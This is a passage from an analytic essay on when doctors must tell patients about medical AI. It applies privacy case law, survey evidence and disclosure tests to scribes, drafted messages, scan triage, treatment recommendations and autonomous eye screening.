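The U.S. Supreme Court confronted the circularity problem in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Police in Baltimore suspected Michael Lee Smith of robbing a woman and then making threatening calls to her. At their request, and without a warrant, the phone company recorded the numbers dialled from his home. The Court held by five votes to three that this was not a search, because phone users know that the company's equipment handles the numbers they dial.

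In a footnote, however, the Court imagined the government announcing on national television that officers could from then on enter any home without a warrant. People might then stop expecting privacy at home. It also imagined a refugee from a totalitarian country who wrongly assumes that American police listen to his calls. The Court said that when outside influences have "conditioned" people's expectations in this way, those expectations cannot determine what the Constitution protects, and "a normative inquiry would be proper". Judges would have to ask how much privacy people are entitled to.

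The footnote would help the 496 patients if the clinic's form counted as conditioning, but the Court didn't explain how to tell conditioning from ordinary learning. The rest of the opinion would help the clinic. To show what phone users know, the Court cited their monthly bills and a "Consumer Information" page in the phone book, which is a lot like a line in an intake form. The page said that the company could often help to identify unwelcome callers. The Court accepted that most people might be "oblivious" to the recording device's more technical functions, but presumed that they had some awareness of this use.

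The U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning about automation in Smith v. Maryland does not apply to a hospital that starts using a program to read scans. Smith complained that the police had learned which numbers he dialled. He conceded that he would have had no claim if he had placed his calls through a human operator, and the Court saw no reason to decide differently because the phone company "has decided to automate". An operator could have told the police the same numbers. A hospital could similarly argue that the program makes no difference, because its patients have always accepted that somebody they never meet will read the scan. But a patient's complaint is about who made the judgement, and that changes when a program replaces a person.

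In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court tried to protect a minimum of privacy. In 1992, federal agents had parked near Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon and pointed a thermal imager at it. Part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm, which suggested that he was growing marijuana under lamps. A search found more than 100 plants. The Court held, by five votes to four, that using the imager was itself a search. It acknowledged that critics often called the *Katz* test circular, but said that people have a minimal expectation of privacy inside their homes, and that failing to protect it would let police technology erode the privacy that the Fourth Amendment guarantees.

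The Court then qualified this minimum by saying that the rule in *Kyllo* applied at least to technology that was "not in general public use". In a footnote, it cited an earlier case in which police had looked into a back garden from an aircraft. The Court had held there that, once flights were routine, nobody could reasonably expect not to be seen from 1,000 feet up.

Justice Stevens, dissenting, called the qualification "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy would probably grow as the equipment became easier to get. He also pointed out that the Court hadn't said how much use was general public use. Manufacturers had made thousands of similar imagers, and anyone could rent one by phone. His criticism applies equally to an expectation-based test for AI. The test would require disclosure when software that reads scans badly is used for 5% of them, but might not once it is used for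 95%.

### Do expectations follow the law?

All of this assumes that people's expectations adjust fairly readily, which Kugler and Strahilevitz tested in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*. They distinguish two kinds of circularity. The first is logical, since judges can't determine what people may reasonably expect by looking up what judges have already decided. Judges could avoid this by finding out what the public thinks. That wouldn't work under the second kind, in which the public simply expects whatever the courts last decided, because public opinion would then just reflect the courts' own decisions.

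Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed Americans two weeks before the Supreme Court decided *Riley v. California* in June 2014, one week after, and again one and two years later. The Court held unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The decision was clear, surprising and widely reported, so it was a good opportunity to see expectations change.

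Participants imagined the police had arrested someone for possessing cocaine or attempted murder. They considered eight searches of the person's phone, such as reading recent text messages, and eight physical searches, such as opening a backpack. For each search, they said whether the person should reasonably expect the police to do it and whether the police could do it without a warrant. The first question is close to a predictive expectation, and the second is about what the law entitles people to. Higher scores in the table mean people expected more privacy.

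| Survey | Participants | Expected privacy in the phone (1–5) | Phone searches thought to need a warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | 700 | 2.79 | 66% |
| One week after | 751 | 3.00 | 72% |
| One year after | 1,399 | 2.74 | 66% |
| Two years after | 1,294 | 2.78 | 65% |

Both measures rose slightly after the decision and were back to their original levels a year later. Answers about physical searches, which the decision didn't affect, never changed significantly. The rise came entirely from the 40% of people who said they had heard of the decision. Their average was 3.19, compared with 2.88 for everyone else.

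At the end of the later surveys, Kugler and Strahilevitz told participants what the Court had decided and asked about phone searches again. Among people who hadn't heard of the decision, expected privacy rose from 2.83 to 3.67. The researchers note that participants may only have been repeating what they had just been told. Still, the result suggests that directly telling people about a decision affects their expectations far more than a news story does.

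These results ease the worry that, under an expectation-based test, a new law or a hospital's press release could quickly change what patients expect. They are less reassuring about a change in practice, which is the main concern in medicine. Kugler and Strahilevitz accept that their study can't rule out people slowly getting used to what the police actually do. *Riley* also gave people more privacy, and they might react differently to losing some.

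Some of their other results are consistent with a slow decline. Between 2014 and 2016, expected privacy fell from 4.03 to 3.75 for police secretly turning on a suspect's webcam, and from 2.67 to 2.47 for facial recognition at sporting events. It also fell for emails that the police obtain from an internet provider. *Riley* can't explain these falls, since that decision favored privacy. But expectations about GPS tracking and phone location records hardly changed, so people had not come to expect less privacy in general.

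Kugler and Strahilevitz think slow change in expectations is unlikely to be a serious problem for privacy law, partly because most people never see the police carry out a search and so can't get used to it. Some medical AI is also out of sight. Patients can see a chatbot, and they may notice an AI scribe if the doctor puts a phone on the desk, but they can't see software reading a scan in another building. Patients may therefore keep expecting a human longest for scans, where many of them care most about who makes the judgement.

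A court might still get those expectations wrong. Scott-Hayward and Fradella (2025) found that few US courts have embraced empirical research on privacy expectations. A judge who reads about medical AI every week could easily assume patients know about it too, and the court may have no survey showing otherwise.

### Are patients getting used to medical AI?

American Medical Association surveys show that the average number of ways a US physician uses AI rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* (2026). But the public seems to have become less keen on AI. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that 42% of US adults were open to AI in their own care in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024. The share who thought AI could make some health care processes more efficient also fell, from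 64% to 55%.

Each poll surveyed about 1,000 people from the same national panel, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The margin for the difference between them is about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 10. Differences in wording could explain part of it, however. A video in Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center's *Public comfort with AI in health care falls, Ohio State survey finds* (2026) describes the earlier survey as "similar" and reports that 40% are "comfortable" with AI. Both the number and the attitude are slightly different.

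Small changes in a survey question can greatly change the results. In the 2024 poll, 70% of people were comfortable with AI taking notes during an appointment, but only 52% of the same people, answering in the same week, were open to AI in their care (Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center, 2024). If pollsters asked about note-taking in one year and about care in general two years later, support would appear to have collapsed.

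*Americans Skip the Bot Doc* (2026), a market-research survey by Angus Reid Forum USA, reports that trust in AI in health care fell from 52% in 2024 to 44% in 2026. The figures are similar to Ohio State's, but Ohio State measured openness to AI rather than trust in it, so this survey is better treated as separate evidence of a decline than as confirmation of its size.

Press coverage can blur the difference between being uncomfortable with AI and wanting its use disclosed. Healthcare Dive describes the Pew Research Center's 2026 findings on disclosure as echoing concerns from 2023, when 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their healthcare provider relied on AI. But someone who is comfortable with AI may still want to be told about it, so comparing the two sets of answers can't show whether attitudes have changed.

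No national survey appears to have asked the same question about disclosure twice, so the available figures should not be read as a trend. The University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* found that only 14–16% of US adults in November 2025 needed neither notification nor a request for permission, which leaves about 85% who wanted one or the other. Plotting that figure between the 62.7% of 2023 and the 72% that Yam and colleagues reported for June 2026 would misleadingly show demand for disclosure rising sharply and then falling, because the earlier and later figures count only people with strong views, while the 85% includes almost everyone who wanted either form of disclosure. AARP's *Artificial Intelligence Usage by Health Care Providers* gives a higher figure, nine in ten, but it surveyed older adults and asked whether patients should have a right to be informed.

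Even a reliable fall in openness to AI would not disprove the circularity objection, because people can expect something they dislike. A patient might become more hostile to medical AI because he now thinks it is everywhere. Under the predictive version of the test, he would no longer be owed disclosure, even though he wants it more than before. The polls do suggest that people haven't come to approve of AI just because it is common, but that matters more for the normative version.

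Ravi Tripathi, Ohio State's chief health informatics officer, expects people's openness to AI in health care to rise again over the next two to five years, as they learn what AI is good for and its use becomes routine. He may be right, but openness fell between 2024 and 2026, even as AI became much more common.

Some hospitals already seem to disclose AI less once their own staff are used to it. EMARKETER's *Patients want more say in how healthcare providers use AI* reports that these hospitals are less likely to mention AI in routine imaging, where radiologists have used it for years, than in messages to patients or explanations of test results. An expectation-based test would not excuse this, because it depends on whether patients expect the software, and radiologists can use it for years without their patients finding out.

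### When the duty should lapse

A duty to disclose can sometimes disappear while the software stays the same without anything being wrong with the duty, contrary to what the circularity objection assumes. If every patient knows that software reads scans, a doctor who doesn't mention it misleads nobody, and every patient can still ask about it, so disclosure would only take up time. Any unfixed errors would still be a reason for better testing, which is separate from the reason for this duty.

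The usual example is automatic electrocardiogram readers, which print a suggested interpretation beside the tracing of the heart's rhythm. Doctors seldom mention them, and hardly anyone thinks this is a scandal. A test requiring an announcement before every electrocardiogram would look excessive.

It isn't clear that patients have come to expect programs that read their tracings, and most have probably never thought about them. A better explanation of why doctors needn't mention these programs is that a doctor normally looks at the tracing too, so the program is decision support and the patient gets the human judgement they expect. If a clinic stopped having anyone check the tracings, its patients could fairly object, even if the machines had been printing suggestions for years.

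Kugler and Strahilevitz defend changing expectations more generally. They argue that people's expectations about privacy are inevitably shaped by things like technology and what others do, and that the public deserves credit for gradually adjusting to reality. In their view, circularity is a serious problem only when expectations change so quickly that consulting them becomes pointless. The same could be true of medicine, where a duty that lapsed over 30 years because people had learned how hospitals work would be much less troubling than one that lapsed in a month because of a form.

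However, someone can come to expect AI without learning anything useful. A patient who thinks "it's probably all computers now" may have no idea whether a doctor checks the result, and may have stopped asking because she assumes she has no choice. Because she expects AI, the predictive version of the test doesn't require disclosure to her, but she is hardly better informed than someone who expects a radiologist.

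### When patients expect AI and don't get it

Expectations could eventually change so much that doctors would have to disclose that they were *not* using AI. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI suggests something like this in Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* (2025). He says that once professional bodies have included AI in their guidelines on the standard of care, providers who don't use AI tools "need to fully inform and get consent from patients", so that patients don't expect the benefits.

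Annmarie Giblin, a lawyer whom Bloomberg Tax also interviewed, describes a woman who goes for a mammogram at a clinic that has chosen not to use AI. The clinic misses a cancer that the software would have caught. Giblin thinks the decision not to use AI could be malpractice, although she doesn't believe the law has reached that point. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, agrees that it hasn't, and says there would first have to be an established consensus that using AI is best practice.

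The expectation-based test covers only AI involvement, so it wouldn't strictly apply to this clinic, but the reason behind it still does. If the woman reasonably assumes that software will check her mammogram and the clinic knows it won't, the clinic's silence leaves her with a false belief about who or what will look for cancer. It would be odd to protect patients who wrongly expect a human but not patients like her.

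The reasonable-patient test would give her a stronger claim, because knowing about a higher chance of missing a cancer could lead her to choose another clinic. In Britain, she could add that the doctor should have mentioned a mammogram with AI as a reasonable alternative. Hatherley's reply to the argument from risk also applies to clinics that don't use AI. If reading mammograms without software falls below an acceptable standard, warning patients would not be enough, and the clinic should buy the software or stop doing mammograms.

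For a long period, some patients will presumably expect AI and others won't. The invented clinic had 504 patients who expected it and 496 who didn't, so it would surprise about half of them whichever method it used. During such a period, the simplest policy is to tell everyone who or what reads the scan, which takes one sentence and doesn't require the clinic to guess what each patient expects.

### Four ways to repair the test

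The most natural way to keep an expectation-based test from letting the duty lapse too easily is to count only normative expectations. Some of the clinic's 504 patients who predict that software will read their scan may still believe that a doctor ought to look at it, and a line in a form doesn't change what a doctor owes them. The Court recommended this kind of inquiry in *Smith*. There is some evidence that such beliefs can persist after a conflicting practice is established. Kugler and Strahilevitz cite a study by Slobogin and Schumacher in which people regarded police informants and searches of bank records as highly intrusive, although courts had approved both for years.

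This repair requires somebody to show that patients really are entitled to a doctor's judgement, which surveys can't establish. Beliefs about entitlement may also weaken over a generation or two, since people often come to accept what everyone does. A judge could keep the duty from weakening with them by deciding what patients are owed regardless of what they believe. But the rule would then depend on doctors' duties rather than patients' expectations, so it would no longer be an expectation-based test.

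A second repair is to let an expectation of AI end the duty only if it came from honest notice, such as a clear statement before the scan that software will read it. The 124 patients who read and understood the clinic's form would then have no further claim, if its vague sentence counted as honest notice. The 496 would keep their protection because nobody had effectively told them about the software. Rumours, news stories and unread forms would not end the duty.

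This repair removes most of the incentive to let expectations drift, but it requires clinics to find out where a patient's beliefs came from. A woman whose brother is a radiologist may know all about the software, and the clinic would still have to tell her, which is a minor nuisance. The repair also treats patients as expecting a human reader until honest notice tells them otherwise, which is a more serious problem. Someone born in 2030 may never have expected a human to read a scan, so the clinic would have no earlier expectation to correct. The test could still be called expectation-based during the transition to AI, but after that it would be a general duty to give notice.

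The third repair is a fixed minimum. Doctors would always have to disclose that they had delegated a judgement to software, and the expectation-based test would apply to everything else. The clinic would have to tell all 1,000 patients that no doctor reads their scans, regardless of the wording on its form or how common the practice became. This resembles the protection for the inside of the home in *Kyllo*, but it would have to leave out that case's qualification about technology in general public use, and anything like the EU's exception for obvious AI. Otherwise the minimum would weaken as AI became routine, just like the duty it was meant to protect.

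A fixed minimum would sometimes require telling people what they already know, but this would take only a sentence. A harder problem is deciding what counts as delegation when a doctor signs whatever the software recommends. The minimum also needs a justification. The Court could appeal to the privacy that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted, but no comparable date fixes how much of a doctor's work a human must do. The best justification is probably that the patient engaged a doctor to make the judgement and is entitled to know if the doctor hasn't made it. Within its scope, the minimum is a fixed duty, so adding it to an expectation-based test means admitting that expectations alone can't settle when disclosure is required. That concession seems worth making for a clinic like this one.

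The last repair is to rely on materiality by requiring doctors to disclose even expected AI if it would matter to a reasonable patient's decision. This would help a patient who suspects AI was involved but isn't sure, if her doctor recommends risky surgery mainly because software did. It would not help a patient with a simple wrist fracture who needs a cast whether a doctor or software reads the X-ray. Materiality is also hard to measure, and relying on it means adopting the rival to the expectation-based test.

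Materiality can lapse too. As patients get used to software, fewer will change their decisions when told about it, so M will fall even if the software is no safer. *Canterbury* also excuses doctors from mentioning dangers that people of average sophistication already know. This fallback would probably last longest for serious treatments, because a patient deciding whether to give up her chance of having children, for example, has good reason to ask where the recommendation came from, even if she has used medical software all her life.

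## The tests applied to six uses of AI in medicine

The choice of test matters more for some uses of AI than for others. All the tests lead to the same result for an AI scribe, but they lead to conflicting results for a recommendation that the doctor rejects.

### How the six uses work

An AI scribe records an appointment, transcribes it and drafts a note from the transcript. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) explains that early versions typically sent the recording and the note to an outside company, where a person checked them. Newer versions send the draft straight to the doctor, who corrects it and decides what goes into the record.

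Other software drafts replies to the messages patients send through a hospital's website or app. A doctor reads each draft, changes whatever is wrong and sends it.

Radiology software can examine each new scan, mark suspected abnormalities, and move scans that look urgent to the top of the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every scan and signs every report.

In Cohen's prostate cancer example, the doctor recommends surgery because a program recommended it. She formally makes the judgement, but Cohen doesn't say how carefully she weighs the program's advice.

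The eye-screening program IDx-DR gives a final result without a clinician's judgement, so practices that don't normally provide eye care can use it. The FDA allowed it onto the market after reviewing a trial with 900 participants.

Cohen also asks what a doctor should tell the patient after overruling the AI. Suppose the AI recommends surgery, but the doctor prefers monitoring and doesn't mention the AI.

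### The verdicts

These verdicts assume that nobody has told the patient about the software. They also assume that patients predict a doctor will read their scans, work out their treatment and write their messages, but have no belief about who types up their notes. The second assumption seems plausible, though no survey has established it.

The normative test here rests on the assumption that patients are entitled to a qualified person's judgement about diagnosis and treatment, but not to have that person do their own typing. Hatherley would ask why this entitlement should require a doctor to disclose decision support. The relevant statute, Texas's Senate Bill 1188, covers AI that practitioners use for diagnosis or to recommend treatment from a patient's records.

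| Use | Who makes the final judgement | Predictive expectation | Normative expectation | Materiality | Texas SB 1188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | Doctor | No | No | No | No |
| Message drafted by AI, edited by a doctor | Doctor | Disclose | No | No | No |
| Software that orders and flags scans | Radiologist | Only if it weakens the radiologist's reading | Only if it weakens the radiologist's reading | Probably not | Disclose |
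| Surgical recommendation the doctor adopts | Doctor, at least formally | Disclose | Disclose | Perhaps | Disclose |
| IDx-DR | Software | Disclose | Disclose | Perhaps, if the result is negative | Disclose |
| Recommendation the doctor overrules | Doctor | No | No | Perhaps | Disclose |

A second Texas law, House Bill 149, could also require disclosure of the scribe and the drafted message, because it covers any use of AI in a health care service.

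Despite the agreement about scribes, wiretapping laws may require a doctor to get a patient's consent before recording. Gerke and Simon discuss a hypothetical patient who wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing new symptoms, but refuses to be recorded. The doctor says she relies on the scribe and asks what the problem is. The patient gives in and never asks about the drugs. An ordinary tape recorder could have had the same effect, so this patient needs protection from recording more than a warning about AI.

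### A message the doctor edited

A patient who gets a reply from her doctor probably predicts that the doctor wrote it, so the predictive test requires disclosure if AI drafted it. The normative test does not require disclosure if she is entitled only to her doctor's judgement about what the reply should say, because a doctor who edits the draft properly has given her that.

UC San Diego Health tells patients about these drafts. It began using them in spring 2023, and its AI governance committee debated whether a notice was necessary. According to *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review, committee members noted that doctors already use other shortcuts when they write, and that generative AI might worry patients. They still chose to add a notice that reads "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed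 by the doctor's name.

Marlene Millen, Ming Tai-Seale and Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego explained the decision in *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (2025). They thought that AI-assisted replies might stand out, especially if they didn't sound like the doctor. Patients might then doubt that the replies were authentic and so trust the doctor less. Hundreds of other institutions had adopted the same tool without clear guidelines on disclosure, so the three asked professional organisations to write some.

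These reasons depend on patients noticing something odd. If the software learned to copy each doctor's style, fewer patients would notice, and these reasons to disclose would be weaker. The argument that silence deceives patients would still hold, because more patients would wrongly believe that their doctor had written to them.

The notice also goes further than Californian law requires, because AB 3030 exempts messages that a doctor has read and reviewed. AB 3030 would not require disclosure in the other five cases either, since generative AI isn't writing to the patient in any of them. The notice says that the doctor edited the message, so it would be false if a busy doctor sent the draft unchanged.

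### Software that orders and flags scans

Texas requires disclosure here because the software helps with diagnosis. The results of the expectation-based tests depend on whether the radiologist still reads each scan as carefully as before. The patient may not know this, and the radiologist may not either, because people are poor judges of how much a first impression has influenced them.

A hospital could test whether the software weakens radiologists' reading by hiding its marks and rankings for a random half of scans. The software would have weakened their reading if, among the scans it didn't mark, they missed more abnormalities when they could see its output than when they couldn't. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* treats this kind of influence as material once AI becomes a meaningful participant in the judgement, but doctors need a measurement like this to know when that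 has happened.

The order of the queue can also harm patients even if it doesn't affect how carefully radiologists read the scans. If a radiologist has 40 scans waiting and spends six minutes on each, they will open the last one nearly four hours after the first. If the software has wrongly put a patient with bleeding in the brain at the bottom, the delay could be disastrous. The expectation-based tests would not require disclosure, because a radiologist made the finding, as the patient expected. The materiality test probably wouldn't either, since a patient in an emergency is unlikely to refuse a scan because of how the hospital sorts its queue. Testing the software would protect this patient better than disclosing its use.

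### A recommendation the doctor adopts

The prostate patient expects his doctor to work out what he should do. If she simply adopts the program's answer, both expectation-based tests require her to tell him. The program's role is less clearly material, because he might accept the operation anyway. Cohen thinks courts would generally not require disclosure.

Cohen compares the case to a young doctor who phones a senior mentor about a difficult diagnosis. The mentor says the young doctor's instincts are wrong and suggests a different disease. The young doctor gives in without quite understanding why, and tells the patient the diagnosis but not where it came from. Cohen isn't sure that this wrongs the patient, because the young doctor has good reason to trust the mentor.

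He suggests two ways to decide. One is to ask what a reasonable patient would expect from a doctor, which depends partly on survey evidence. The other is to decide how a doctor ought to behave, whatever surveys find. This is close to the choice between the predictive and normative tests.

For the second approach, Cohen considers Howard Brody's 1989 proposal that a doctor should disclose the basis for a recommendation and answer the patient's questions about it, in effect by thinking out loud. Under this standard, the doctor would tell the prostate patient about the program. But Cohen points out that doctors often don't mention the colleagues and journal articles they rely on either, so much ordinary practice would fail Brody's standard.

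Cohen's proposal for changing the law is narrower. He finds the reasons for disclosure strongest when a doctor lacks good grounds to believe the program is right, or when hospital policy or an insurer restricts the doctor's freedom to disregard it. For example, if the insurer will pay for surgery only when the program recommends it, the patient should hear about that restriction. This seems right, because the patient thinks he is getting his doctor's advice, and the doctor may not have been free to give different advice.

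### A screening result nobody reads

The case for materiality is stronger when IDx-DR gives a negative result. A patient with a positive result will see an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm, but a patient with a negative result may not be examined again for 12 months and relies entirely on the software until then. She therefore has more reason to want to know that nobody looked at her images.

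She might still be content with the result. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a Gallup poll suggesting that providers underestimate how willing patients are to let AI make decisions about their care, though human oversight is what reassures patients. IDx-DR doesn't need a clinician to check each result, so some patients would probably object. But the poll measured comfort, and a patient who is uncomfortable with the software may still prefer it to making another appointment.

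The normative test's assumption is weakest here. The patient's own doctor may never have offered to examine her retinas and may not be qualified to do so. Perhaps she is entitled only to accurate screening, in which case the normative test would not require disclosure. The predictive test would still require it if she assumed the practice was sending her images to a specialist.

### A recommendation the doctor overrules

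When a doctor overrules the software, the patient gets the human judgement he expected, so neither expectation-based test requires disclosure. But the disagreement might matter a good deal to the patient's decision.

Suppose the doctor and the program each choose the better of two treatments for 80% of patients, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They will disagree in the remaining 32%, and in those cases each will be right half the time. When they disagree, a patient who hears only the doctor's recommendation might reasonably think it has an 80% chance of being right, although the disagreement has reduced that to 50%.

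This example may be unfair to the doctor. If she has considered the program's advice and still disagrees, she may have information that the program didn't use, such as how much the patient fears incontinence. Her recommendation would then have a better than even chance of being right. But a reasonable patient could still want a second opinion before turning down surgery for cancer.

Senate Bill 1188 requires the doctor to say that she uses AI, but apparently not that she has rejected its recommendation. If she says only "I used a computer program to help with this", the patient may assume that the program's recommendation matched hers. On the same figures, a recommendation shared by both has a 94% chance of being right (64 ÷ 68). The disclosure could therefore make him more confident than silence would have, when the program's different recommendation is a reason to be less confident. A doctor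 who mentions the program in a case like this should also say what it recommended.

### Where practitioners draw the line

Health leaders still disagree about how much hospitals should disclose. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) covers a September 2026 debate on this question. The participants were the chief health information officer of Mass General Brigham (a large hospital system in Boston), the chief executive of K Health (a company that provides online care with the help of AI), and a cardiologist from ARPA-H (a US government agency that funds health research).

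*When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, an article in *Swiss Medical Weekly*, concludes that doctors often don't need to tell patients about AI, but must get specific consent if the AI makes decisions instead of supporting them, or if patients' data go to a third party. Doctors would therefore need consent to use IDx-DR or a scribe that sends recordings to an outside company, although none of the four tests in the table requires them to disclose a scribe.

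Susannah Rose, whom Kusterbeck interviewed, also considers how risky the software is and whether it would change the patient's care. She recommends formal consent if the software suggests a significant change to the treatment plan, which could include the prostate recommendation when the doctor adopts it. If the patient's care doesn't change, she thinks doctors may not need to notify the patient. Her approach would probably let a doctor overrule the program without mentioning it, even though the patient might have found it useful to know about the disagreement. The framework by Mello, Char and Xu, which considers the risk of harm and what patients can do with the information, could support disclosure in that case if the patient had time to get a second opinion.

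### What a doctor could apply before an appointment

Senate Bill 1188 is the easiest of the four to apply in advance, because a practice can decide whether the bill covers a product when it buys the software. Some products will be borderline, but a lawyer can settle the question for all the practice's patients at once.

A doctor can sometimes apply the normative test beforehand too. It requires a view about what doctors owe their patients, but not a survey. With IDx-DR, she can tell from the design who makes the judgement. The prostate case is harder, because she may not know in advance whether she will weigh the program's advice or just accept it. She could make this easier by reaching her own conclusion before she looks at the program's. For software that orders and flags scans, she would need evidence about its effect on radiologists, which her hospital may never have collected.

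The predictive test needs data that nobody appears to have, about who patients think reads their scans, recommends their treatment and writes their messages.

Applying the materiality test would take even more work, because somebody would have to run the missing experiment on consent for each treatment, and a court would have to set a threshold. For the overruled recommendation, researchers would also have to test how patients respond when they hear that the doctor and the program disagreed.

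Cohen considers an approach that doesn't require knowing what most patients want. A doctor could ask each patient whether they want to know how she reached her recommendation, and mention the AI only to those who say yes. But he doubts that people can tell whether they want information before they know what it is. Asking the patient would be like telling someone that a lot of people were talking about them yesterday, then asking whether they want to know what was said. The doctor could avoid this problem by asking whether the patient wants to hear about the computer program she used, but that would already disclose it.
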